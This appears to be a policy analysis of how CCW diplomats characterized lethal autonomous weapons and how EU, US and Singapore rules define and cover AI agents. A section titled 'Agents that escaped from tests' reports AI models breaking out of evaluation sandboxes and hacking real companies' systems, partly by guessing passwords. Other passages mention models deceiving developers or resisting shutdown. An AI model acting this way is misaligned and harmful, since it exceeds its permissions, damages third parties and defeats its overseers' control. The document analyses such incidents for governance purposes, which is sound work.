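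France objected that the law of armed conflict does not define lethality, and said the text should also cover weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The ICRC opposed diluting the paragraph any further. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already urged states not to let anyone weaken or narrow the characterization. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb to an autonomous weapon but survived. Norway warned against a test that nobody could apply until the weapon had fired.

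The chair told delegates that he needed the words "with lethal force" to get consensus. France then accepted them because subparagraph (b) would still cover weapons used to injure or to damage. As compromises, Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil suggested "physical force", while the United States was open to dropping "lethal". A United Nations transcript records that on 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft report but asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was still working on it.

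The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is closer to Russia's proposal than to the American one. It sounds as if a weapon counts only after it has killed someone. Shortly before the adoption, however, the chair put several understandings on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, one was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, including the manner of engagement. A munition that can kill therefore counts even if it has only ever hit empty lorries.

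France and the ICRC thus kept most of the coverage they wanted, and the United States and Russia got a reference to death in the main sentence. The phrase leaves out systems that cannot kill, such as a jammer that only disrupts a drone's radio link. Subparagraph (b) helps only with weapons that are also capable of killing, so Panama's worry remains for weapons that can maim but never kill, though few military weapons are likely to be of that kind.

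### Capability instead of purpose

The main sentence tests what a system can do, and three states wanted it to test what the system is designed to do. Israel proposed replacing "can" with "is designed to", arguing that definitions of weapons usually depend on design because it reflects their intended use. India agreed but said this was not a red line. China went further and asked for the wording "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its example was a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield, which could in extreme circumstances hit and kill someone.

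China's example of flares is reasonable, but its wording would have excluded much more. Norway pointed out that designers intend most weapons to have a certain physical effect, which soldiers then use for different purposes. Engineers built the Harpy to destroy radars, so under China's wording it would fall outside the characterization, even though its explosion can kill a radar's crew. Only weapons made to attack people would clearly remain covered.

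Norway also called design intent a very fickle thing to prove. The chair recalled the German 88-millimetre gun, which began as an anti-aircraft weapon and proved extremely effective against tanks. India had argued earlier that day that "designed to" differs from "primarily designed to", the disputed wording in the CCW's Protocol III on incendiary weapons. That distinction reduces the problem of weapons with several purposes, but whether the definition covers a weapon can still depend on the manufacturer's account of its own intentions.

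The chair accidentally dropped the word "can" when rewriting the sentence on 31 August to describe components "that operate together to identify, select and engage" a target. Ireland noticed that the new wording might refer only to what the designers intended. Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also wanted "can" back, and the final text uses "is capable of". Before the adoption, the chair recorded that the characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them.

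South Africa had suggested requiring that a weapon can "positively" identify a target, to introduce some certainty. Norway agreed with the aim but not with including the requirement in the characterization, because that would exempt weapons that are bad at recognising their targets, which are the more worrying ones.

But the adopted text has no standard of performance either, so the maker of an unreliable munition could still argue, as Uber might have argued about its test cars, that the system is not "capable of identifying" anything. The group's decision not to add "positively" is a good answer to that argument, but a sentence stating that poor accuracy does not exempt a weapon would be better.

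### A specific group of targets

Under subparagraph (a), a system remains covered even if, before it strikes, a human being "designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. Without this rule, almost any manufacturer could claim that its weapon is not autonomous, because someone had programmed it to recognize a tank, for example.

The subparagraph then excludes a system when the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Ordinary homing missiles fired at a chosen ship are therefore not covered. A programmer who loads a list of vehicle types at a factory cannot take a weapon out of the characterization, because the exclusion requires the people responsible for the attack to choose the targets.

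China wanted to delete the rule that keeps pre-programmed weapons in the definition, because it considered the rule vague and feared it would cover missiles. Norway would have preferred to drop the exclusion. The chair warned that removing either provision would undo the agreement on the text.

Pakistan raised the most serious objection. It said that in practice soldiers determine groups of targets by their characteristics. An officer might describe a group as "the tanks in that valley". If this counts as a specific group of targets, the exclusion cancels the rule before it, and the characterization "captures very little". The text would then not cover a munition that searches a wide area for anything matching a broad profile, even though Pakistan considered such a munition the clearest example of what the group had met to discuss.

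The ICRC saw the same risk and proposed changing "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that each member of the group would have to be a specific military objective. Switzerland, Norway, Austria, Bangladesh and others supported this. Russia said it could accept "specific" before "group" but not before "targets". Its explanation is hard to follow in the software transcript of the English interpretation, but it concerned whether the target is the whole group or each of its members. The difference between the wordings was subtle enough that Brazil, later that morning, listed Russia among the states that wanted the ICRC's version.

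The chair also preferred his own order, arguing that the ICRC's wording would treat every member of the group as an individual target and so make the word "group" unnecessary. Mexico, Pakistan and Austria were willing to remove the word and refer only to the specific target or targets. The chair kept "group" in the text and addressed the objection in a statement for the record.

On 4 September he explained that a specific group is one that the personnel have determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system determines what to attack is not a specific group, so it does not take the system out of the characterization. This distinction is very close to what Pakistan had requested, and the 2023 US directive makes the same one.

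The chair's explanation solves the problem for anyone who knows about it, but a lawyer who reads only paragraph 25 could still conclude that "all tanks in this valley" is a specific group. A state that copies the paragraph into its own law should therefore copy the explanation too, preferably into the definition itself.

### How long a choice lasts

Brazil was worried that the situation could change before the weapon attacks. If an officer fires a missile at a ship two minutes away, it will probably arrive before much has changed. But a loitering munition assigned to a specific vehicle may circle for hours or even days before it attacks, and by then the vehicle may be parked beside a school. Brazil proposed that the exclusion apply only if the personnel also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement.

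The chair's revision that afternoon required people to determine "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Singapore objected that nobody can specify the exact moment when a missile or torpedo will strike a moving target, and India made the same point about cruise missiles. Türkiye explained that the original exclusion required people to determine only the target, while the revision required them to determine the timing too. Since fewer weapons could meet both conditions, more would count as autonomous.

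Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and Germany agreed the next day that this might fit better, according to a United Nations transcript. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances of a battle in advance. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", which would let personnel set time limits without predicting the exact second of impact. India thought the issue belonged among the measures in later paragraphs, which already dealt with an operation's duration and area.

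On 4 September the chair recorded understandings that explain the exclusion without mentioning time. They fit a version of the text in which determining the target is enough. Anyone who has to classify a munition that loiters for a long time should check the exact wording of subparagraph (a) in the official report. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report with the drafts on its page for the meeting.

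Brazil was right about the danger, because a choice of target becomes a less reliable guide as conditions change. India's solution has a flaw. The later paragraphs, including the limits on duration, apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so if the exclusion takes a munition out of that category, this text does not limit how long it can operate. The law of armed conflict still applies, as France pointed out, but it does not set a limit in hours. The American wording would have been a workable compromise, because an officer can decide that an attack must be over by three o'clock without knowing when the munition will strike.

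### The four systems under paragraph 25

The table applies the text to the four test systems, using the chair's explanation of a specific group and assuming that the exclusion has no condition about time.

| System and order | Who determines the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | the gun, using criteria people set | covered |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | the officer | excluded |
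| Loitering munition sent to attack any tank in a stated area for two hours | the munition | covered |
| The same munition sent against one identified formation of six tanks | the officer determines the group, and the munition which tank to hit | excluded |
| Targeting software that proposes targets to an officer who decides | the officer | not covered |
| The same software connected to a launcher, with no human decision in between | the software | covered |

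The Phalanx meets the condition about loss of life even if it only fires at missiles, because its shells can kill a pilot. Czechia had asked for care to avoid automatically including defensive systems. Norway saw no harm in including them, since they raise few concerns about human control and later rules could regulate them lightly. The adopted wording has no general exemption for defensive systems, but states could add one under subparagraph (c).

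The Harpy also counts, because its crew chooses only a type of radar to attack. Earlier British, Chinese and Russian descriptions all left it out. But China and Russia joined the consensus on a text that covers at least one weapon from the 1990s, and Britain welcomed the report.

Whether the definition covers a loitering munition can depend on the order an officer gives. In one case, an officer draws a square ten kilometres wide on a map and tells the munition to attack any tank it finds there within two hours. The officer has determined a set of potential targets, but the munition determines which of them to destroy, so the definition covers it. In another, a reconnaissance drone has filmed six tanks at a crossroads, and the officer sends the munition against that formation. It may hit any of the six, but the officer has determined the group, so the system falls outside the definition for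 this attack.

The second result holds only if the munition can limit its attack to the formation it was sent to hit. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to arrive and the tanks drive at 30 kilometres an hour. They could then be anywhere within ten kilometres of the crossroads, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. If the munition can recognise tanks but cannot distinguish these six from others, it will attack the first tank it finds. Although the order names a formation, it then works like an order to hit any tank in an area three times the size of the officer's square. An inspector should therefore check what the munition can recognise as well as what the officer wrote.

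The two orders also show that paragraph 25 combines a capability test with a use test. The main sentence depends on what the munition can do, while the exclusion depends on what the personnel do in a particular attack. This partly meets the objection British ministers raised in 2024, that a capability test would cover weapons whose users never let them act autonomously. But it makes the munition harder to review before an army buys it, because nobody has given an order yet. The safest course is to review it as an autonomous weapon if it can accept the first kind of order. The Pentagon does much the same with weapons that have both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode.

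For targeting software, the exclusion depends on whether the officer really decides. Paragraph 25 does not specify how much thought it takes to "determine" a target. If an officer approves 60 proposals in an hour without opening the evidence, the army could still claim the exclusion. The report's requirements on human judgment and control would help, but they apply only to systems that meet the characterization. A drafter could close the gap by requiring personnel to assess information about each target or group before determining it.

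### Whether it has to be watertight

Pakistan told the group on 31 August that the characterization need not and could not be watertight. The characterization describes what the discussions are about, and separate paragraphs contain the prohibitions and other measures. Pakistan said that no arms control instrument under the CCW began with a perfect description of its subject, and that states refine such descriptions through negotiation and practice. Ireland thought it futile to seek an exact text before negotiations had begun.

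This argument is persuasive for a report that creates no new obligations. If a gap in paragraph 25 leaves out a munition today, its owner avoids no binding obligation. The group had less than a week left, and a longer search for perfect wording could have ended with no text at all.

Norway agreed that the text could stay imperfect, but warned that some flaws are harder to fix than others. It expected states to find it easier to narrow a broad text later than to widen a narrow one. Any party can block either change under the consensus rule, but states that want strong rules are more likely to give way. They would lose the treaty by refusing one they find too narrow, while states that own autonomous weapons can refuse one they find too broad and carry on as before. This supports Norway's preference for a broad starting point.

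Pakistan's own conduct supports this, since it was relaxed about precision in general but fought hard over "specific group of targets", because a loose reading of those words could have made the characterization meaningless. A working text can leave some uncertainty at its edges, such as whether a weather station is part of a missile battery, but not much about its central example. Anyone who uses paragraph 25 in a statute or a contract needs more precision than the diplomats did, because duties would follow from it immediately.

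### The Review Conference in November

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its work and decide by consensus how to continue. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half. Brazil spoke for 39 of these states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, on 31 August, and the African parties made a similar statement. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027 on a binding instrument with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the group's text does not contain.

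At a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. It wanted a mandate to negotiate, and said another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China called for a new mandate that all the parties could accept, but did not insist on a treaty. Türkiye had joined the September consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations, and maintained that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

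The United States had worked actively on paragraph 25, but helping to draft a characterization does not commit a state to negotiating a treaty. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in September that Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, had named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November. Russia blocked a text on binding rules, and Løvold holds the United States responsible as well. NPR reported that the parties extended the process until 2028 and left open the legal form of any result. A treaty therefore remained possible, but its supporters did not get the commitment to negotiate one that they had asked for.

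Nobody yet knows whether paragraph 25 will set the scope of a treaty, a political declaration or voluntary guidelines, and its wording may depend on the answer. A state can easily accept that its ship-defence gun is an autonomous weapon while the label brings no obligations. If the parties move towards binding rules, states that own such weapons will have a stronger reason to use subparagraph (c) to exclude them from the definition.

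## How current rules reach AI agents

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and uses software tools to pursue a goal over several steps. An AI travel agent might search for flights, compare them with its user's calendar and pay with the user's card. Diplomats in Geneva could name three functions that make a weapon autonomous, but an agent may do almost anything a computer can do. Most of the laws that now apply to agents do not define them. These laws cover agents because a definition of AI is broad enough, because a company sells them for a regulated purpose, or because of the harm they might cause.

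### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 3(1), such a system is machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12, in the preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

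"Some degree" is a very low threshold. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a system as independent enough if it produces an output by itself, even if a person has to type in every input. Only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement fail the test. A chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works unattended all night therefore both pass. Neither would count as autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 unless it could change its own goal or domain of use.

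The word "infers" excludes far more software than the word "autonomy" does. The guidelines exclude basic data processing that follows explicit instructions. For example, a script that pays every approved invoice at midnight acts with less human involvement than a chatbot, but it is not an AI system, because it only carries out rules that a programmer wrote. If a company replaces the script with an agent that reads the invoices and works out which ones to pay, the definition covers the agent. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) repeat that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act.

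The 2025 guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it is hard to imagine a reading that excludes an agent built on a modern language model.

### The Commission's guidance on agents

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk also concludes, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it is usually also a system because it has an interface. The Commission writes "typically" because people use the term "AI agent" for different things and the Act does not define it.

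A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) largely equates the category with what engineers call foundation models. The difference between model and system determines who owes which duties. If a small firm builds an AI travel agent on a large laboratory's model, the laboratory has the duties for the model and the firm has those for the system.

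Some of these duties already apply. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, so a shopping agent must not pressure a confused customer into a ruinous purchase. Since August 2026, its transparency rules have also applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. For example, an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table may have to make clear that it is not a person.

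The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible topic for its advice. The Commission is right that the Act can cover agents without a new definition. But the existing definition covers a chatbot and an agent that runs all night in the same way, so any difference in their treatment has to come from elsewhere in the law.

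### High risk depends on intended purpose

The Act's most detailed duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, many of which are intended for use in listed areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Autonomy does not decide whether a system is high-risk, so a simple program that scores job applicants can be high-risk even if an agent that runs a company's entire travel budget is not.

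The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by sources such as its instructions, promotional materials and technical documents. This design-intent test suits agents badly because providers sell them for open-ended work. Suppose a provider sells an office agent for email, calendars and research, and a manager asks it to read 300 CVs and pick ten people to interview. The agent is now doing the work of a high-risk hiring tool, although its provider never described it as one.

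Article 25 partly deals with this by transferring the provider's duties to a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. One typed request could therefore make the manager's employer responsible for risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the agent complies. Few small firms would realise this. The maker is in a stronger position if its terms forbid using the agent for hiring, but not if its advertisements show a recruiter sorting CVs, because promotional material counts as evidence of intent under the definition.

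A provider can also argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, as when it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption resembles the ones employers used in New York City, but it is harder to abuse. A system that profiles people in a listed area is always high-risk, and an agent that evaluates 300 applicants almost certainly profiles them. A provider that relies on the exemption must also document its reasoning.

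The EU AI Act handles human supervision better than many laws on automated decisions. An employer cannot exempt a high-risk agent by having a clerk approve its choices. Article 14 requires effective human oversight and specifically mentions automation bias. Legislators can therefore debate whether the clerk's review is good enough without first deciding whether the law applies.

According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the deadline for these duties in the listed areas moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as machinery follow in August 2028. Until December 2027, few of the Act's duties apply to an agent that ranks job applicants in the EU, although data protection rules on automated decisions can already apply.

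### Autonomy as a sign of systemic risk

Autonomy matters more in the rules for models. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as evaluating the models, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

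A laboratory might train a fairly small model to operate a computer for days at a time. The model could fall below the compute threshold and still be more dangerous than a larger one that only writes text. The Commission could designate the smaller model because of what it can do without help.

Annex XIII does not specify how much autonomy is enough for a model to be designated. Developers therefore find it hard to predict a designation, but also hard to build a model just below the threshold, as carmakers can with level 2. An agent's autonomy also depends partly on software added by someone other than the model's developer, so an official who evaluates the model alone could underestimate both its autonomy and its risk. For example, the same model might only answer questions in one company's product but control a bank account in another's.

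### The military exclusion

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* summarises the Act as exempting systems "exclusively designed for" military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2(3) is wider in one respect, because it excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for those purposes, with or without modification. An agent designed for ordinary commercial use can therefore be outside the Act while an army uses it to compile target lists. If the defence ministry uses the same agent to screen applicants for civilian jobs, that use is not exclusively military and the Act can apply.

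As a result, the AI Act does not fill the gap that the Geneva definition leaves for software that proposes targets to an officer.

### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). OpenAI later found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during similar tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, partly by guessing passwords.

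These incidents started the first serious dispute about how far the AI Act reaches, and it has little to do with autonomy. The agents plainly acted without human intervention. The disagreement is about when the Act begins to apply, which Schuett treats as a separate part of a rule's scope. Three provisions protect research:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
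- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the definitions together create a gap. The duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents apply only once a provider has placed it on the market. A laboratory's most capable model may be in testing for months before then, and may never reach the market.

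Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, similarly told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

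Scannell has the better reading of "putting into service". The Act defines it as supplying a system for first use, to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face, and breaking into that company was not the model's intended purpose. The official's argument is sensible as policy, but it depends on the effects of an escape, whereas the Act's main triggers are things a company does. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, similarly told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation whose concepts, such as placing on the market, fit awkwardly with a model that has not been released but has interacted with real systems.

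The exception for real-world testing may not cover an agent that breaks out by accident either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that real-world tests fall outside the development exemption, but the Act describes them as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company that plans a careful trial with real customers therefore loses the exemption, while one whose agent breaks out by accident may keep it and be in a better legal position despite taking less care.

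The Commission has a stronger argument that does not require the escape itself to count as a release. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, at every stage of a model's life, starting with the main training run. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the Commission's plans, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is fairly strong if the company has released the model that escaped, or releases it later, because the duty also covers the period before release.

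The case for coverage under the EU AI Act is weaker for a model that a company never releases. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) separates the duties that apply to covered models before release from the question of whether purely internal models are covered at all. Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the EU. On this reading, the Act would apply unless the company developed and deployed the system only for scientific research and development. The Act would not cover testing before that internal deployment.

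Suppose a laboratory tests a coding agent in a sealed environment in March. In April it gives the agent to its engineers in Dublin, who use it to maintain the payroll software. On Pistillo's reading, the Act applies to the April use but not the March tests. If the engineers use the agent only to run experiments on new models, the laboratory can argue that the research exclusion still applies, although commercial development may not count as scientific research.

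Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act. Recital 97 partly supports both the warning and the assumption. It treats a model as placed on the market when the company that made it builds it into a system and then sells that system or puts it into service. It exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps build the next commercial product might well be essential to that product, and a break-in that exposes customers' data could affect their rights. But the recital concerns how a company uses its model, so it also applies poorly to an unplanned break-in.

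The dispute also affects reporting. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Act required this report but may not require companies to report future incidents. OpenAI did not report an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the escape. That view is hard to reconcile with accepting that everything in a test environment is outside the Commission's authority.

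The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers later that month. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, it also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds against either company, it could fine that company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

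A court may eventually decide the point, but legislators could settle it sooner by making the exemption conditional on containment. The Act could exempt testing as long as the system cannot affect anyone outside the test, and apply its duties on security and incident reporting as soon as it does. Ordinary research would stay exempt, but a developer could no longer rely on the exemption after an escape by saying the escape was unintended.

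### California and New York: autonomy in the harm

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of an AI model mentions autonomy in much the same way as the EU's, as something that "varies", so the word excludes almost nothing. Autonomy does more work in the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three things:

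1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It engages in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and managing these risks. A developer cannot avoid the second item by appointing a human overseer in name only, because the oversight has to be meaningful. This requirement improves on laws that cover only decisions a machine makes alone.

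But the second item leaves out attacks that a person closely directs. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to break into a hospital network, and reads and approves every step it proposes. That is a good deal of human supervision, and the statute does not require the supervisor to be the developer or to have good intentions, so on a literal reading the item does not cover this attack. It would cover the attack if the criminal left the agent to finish unsupervised, even though the patients would be in the same danger.

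New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Its list of incidents that could require a report also included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended text is the one that applies from January 2027.

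New York's original 2025 phrase, though shorter, could cover more than California's. Suppose an agent attacks a bank with a human on the loop, an engineer who is watching and could stop it but does nothing. California's wording may exclude the agent because it requires the absence of oversight, intervention and supervision, and the engineer was arguably providing oversight. New York's original wording required only the absence of intervention, so it would include the agent because the engineer did not intervene.

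Neither law would have treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a catastrophe. It was a cyberattack by models acting on their own, the kind of conduct California's law describes, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. That could cover some escapes, but not one in which the agent found an open connection without deceiving the developer.

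California avoids the EU's argument about unreleased models. Pistillo points out that SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Illinois's newer law lists development among its triggers, according to 虎嗅网, but its main disclosure duties, like California's, still depend on deployment.

### Federal definitions and NIST

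US federal law has mentioned software agents since 2018. That year's defence act defined AI in five parts, and later laws and bills often borrow the definition. One part covers a system designed to act rationally, such as "an intelligent software agent or embodied robot", which achieves goals through perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, decision-making and acting. This part sets no minimum level of independence from humans, so an agent that asks permission for every step still fits. A bill that adopts the definition covers agents without defining them again.

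The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit very large models to a federal evaluation programme. The bill treats autonomous action mainly as a loss of control, which includes a system acting against its instructions, changing its safety limits without permission or undermining attempts to shut it down. An agent that carries out a harmful order as instructed is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but its action is not a loss of control.

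The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, used the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" for AI systems in its 2023 risk management framework. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about agent security and had to be more specific. The center described an agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. The request focused on systems whose actions can make lasting changes outside the system.

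Whether an agent changes anything outside itself is a more useful boundary than whether it has "some degree" of independence. An agent that reads a folder and shows its user a summary makes no such change, but it would if it emailed the summary to a customer or deleted the folder. An inspector can check this from the agent's permissions, without judging how independent it is. The boundary misses software that only advises, such as an agent that recommends whom to dismiss. The request for information imposed no duties, and neither did the AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST announced the following month.

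### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use agents. The authority describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps to reach a goal, but does not try to define them precisely. It asks organisations to consider what data and tools an agent can reach, how much it decides for itself, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

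An organisation is then supposed to limit the agent before it starts work and require human approval at important points, such as a large payment or a permanent deletion. The authority warns that people who approve many requests may stop checking them properly. The organisation therefore partly chooses how autonomous the agent is. The same agent can need much more supervision if it can send money than if it only drafts emails.

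That flexibility is much easier to allow in guidance than in law. Singapore can let each organisation judge how reversible an action is because its framework is voluntary and nobody is fined for getting it wrong. A statute with penalties would need firmer terms, such as an amount of money or a list of actions.

The table compares the texts by the functions they consider, how absent the human must be, and what decides coverage.

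| Text | Functions | Human-absence threshold | Test of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI system | inferring how to generate outputs | very low; only full manual operation falls outside | design |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in listed areas | tasks such as screening job applicants | none; human oversight is a duty | intended purpose, with duties shifting if a user changes it |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | general capabilities | none fixed; autonomy is one criterion | training compute, or designation based largely on capability |
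| California SB 53: catastrophic risk | cyberattacks and certain crimes | no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | foreseeable harm from a very large model |
| California SB 53: catastrophic risk | evading control | none stated | foreseeable harm from a very large model |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | conduct that would be a serious enough crime | no meaningful intervention | harm involving a very large model |
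| US defence act of 2018: software agents | perceiving, planning, deciding and acting | none stated | design |
| NIST request, 2026 | actions with lasting effects outside the system | discretionary action; no fixed level | capability |
| Singapore framework, 2026 | planning and acting over several steps | a matter of degree | how an organisation sets up and uses the agent |

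## Drafting and testing a definition for AI agents

A rule that applies only to AI agents, such as a duty to log their actions or insure against their mistakes, needs a definition of "AI agent". Researchers have proposed several, which differ mainly in what they measure.

### What researchers measure

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other software. They listed four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

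1. Underspecification: people give it a goal without spelling out how to reach it.
2. Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
3. Goal-directedness: it acts as if it were pursuing a particular measurable objective.
4. Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

They consider autonomy closest to directness of impact. In their view, a factory robot that runs for weeks without an operator is highly autonomous but not an agent, because it affects only the product it makes.

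Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use scales from 0 to 5. They rate a system's autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
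| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a computer. A rule with a threshold for autonomy alone would treat them alike. The efficacy scale separates them, but it distinguishes only simulated environments, environments where a human has to carry out the system's suggestions, and physical environments with tangible objects. An agent that moves money out of a bank account fits none of these categories well, so a drafter would need to add one for direct action on other people's computer systems.

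Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ask what remains for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | gives feedback and answers questions while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | steps in only if the agent is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action |
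| 5 | Observer | can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Developers could run the same model with the same tools at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An inspector can observe much of that decision by noting when the product stops to ask for user input.

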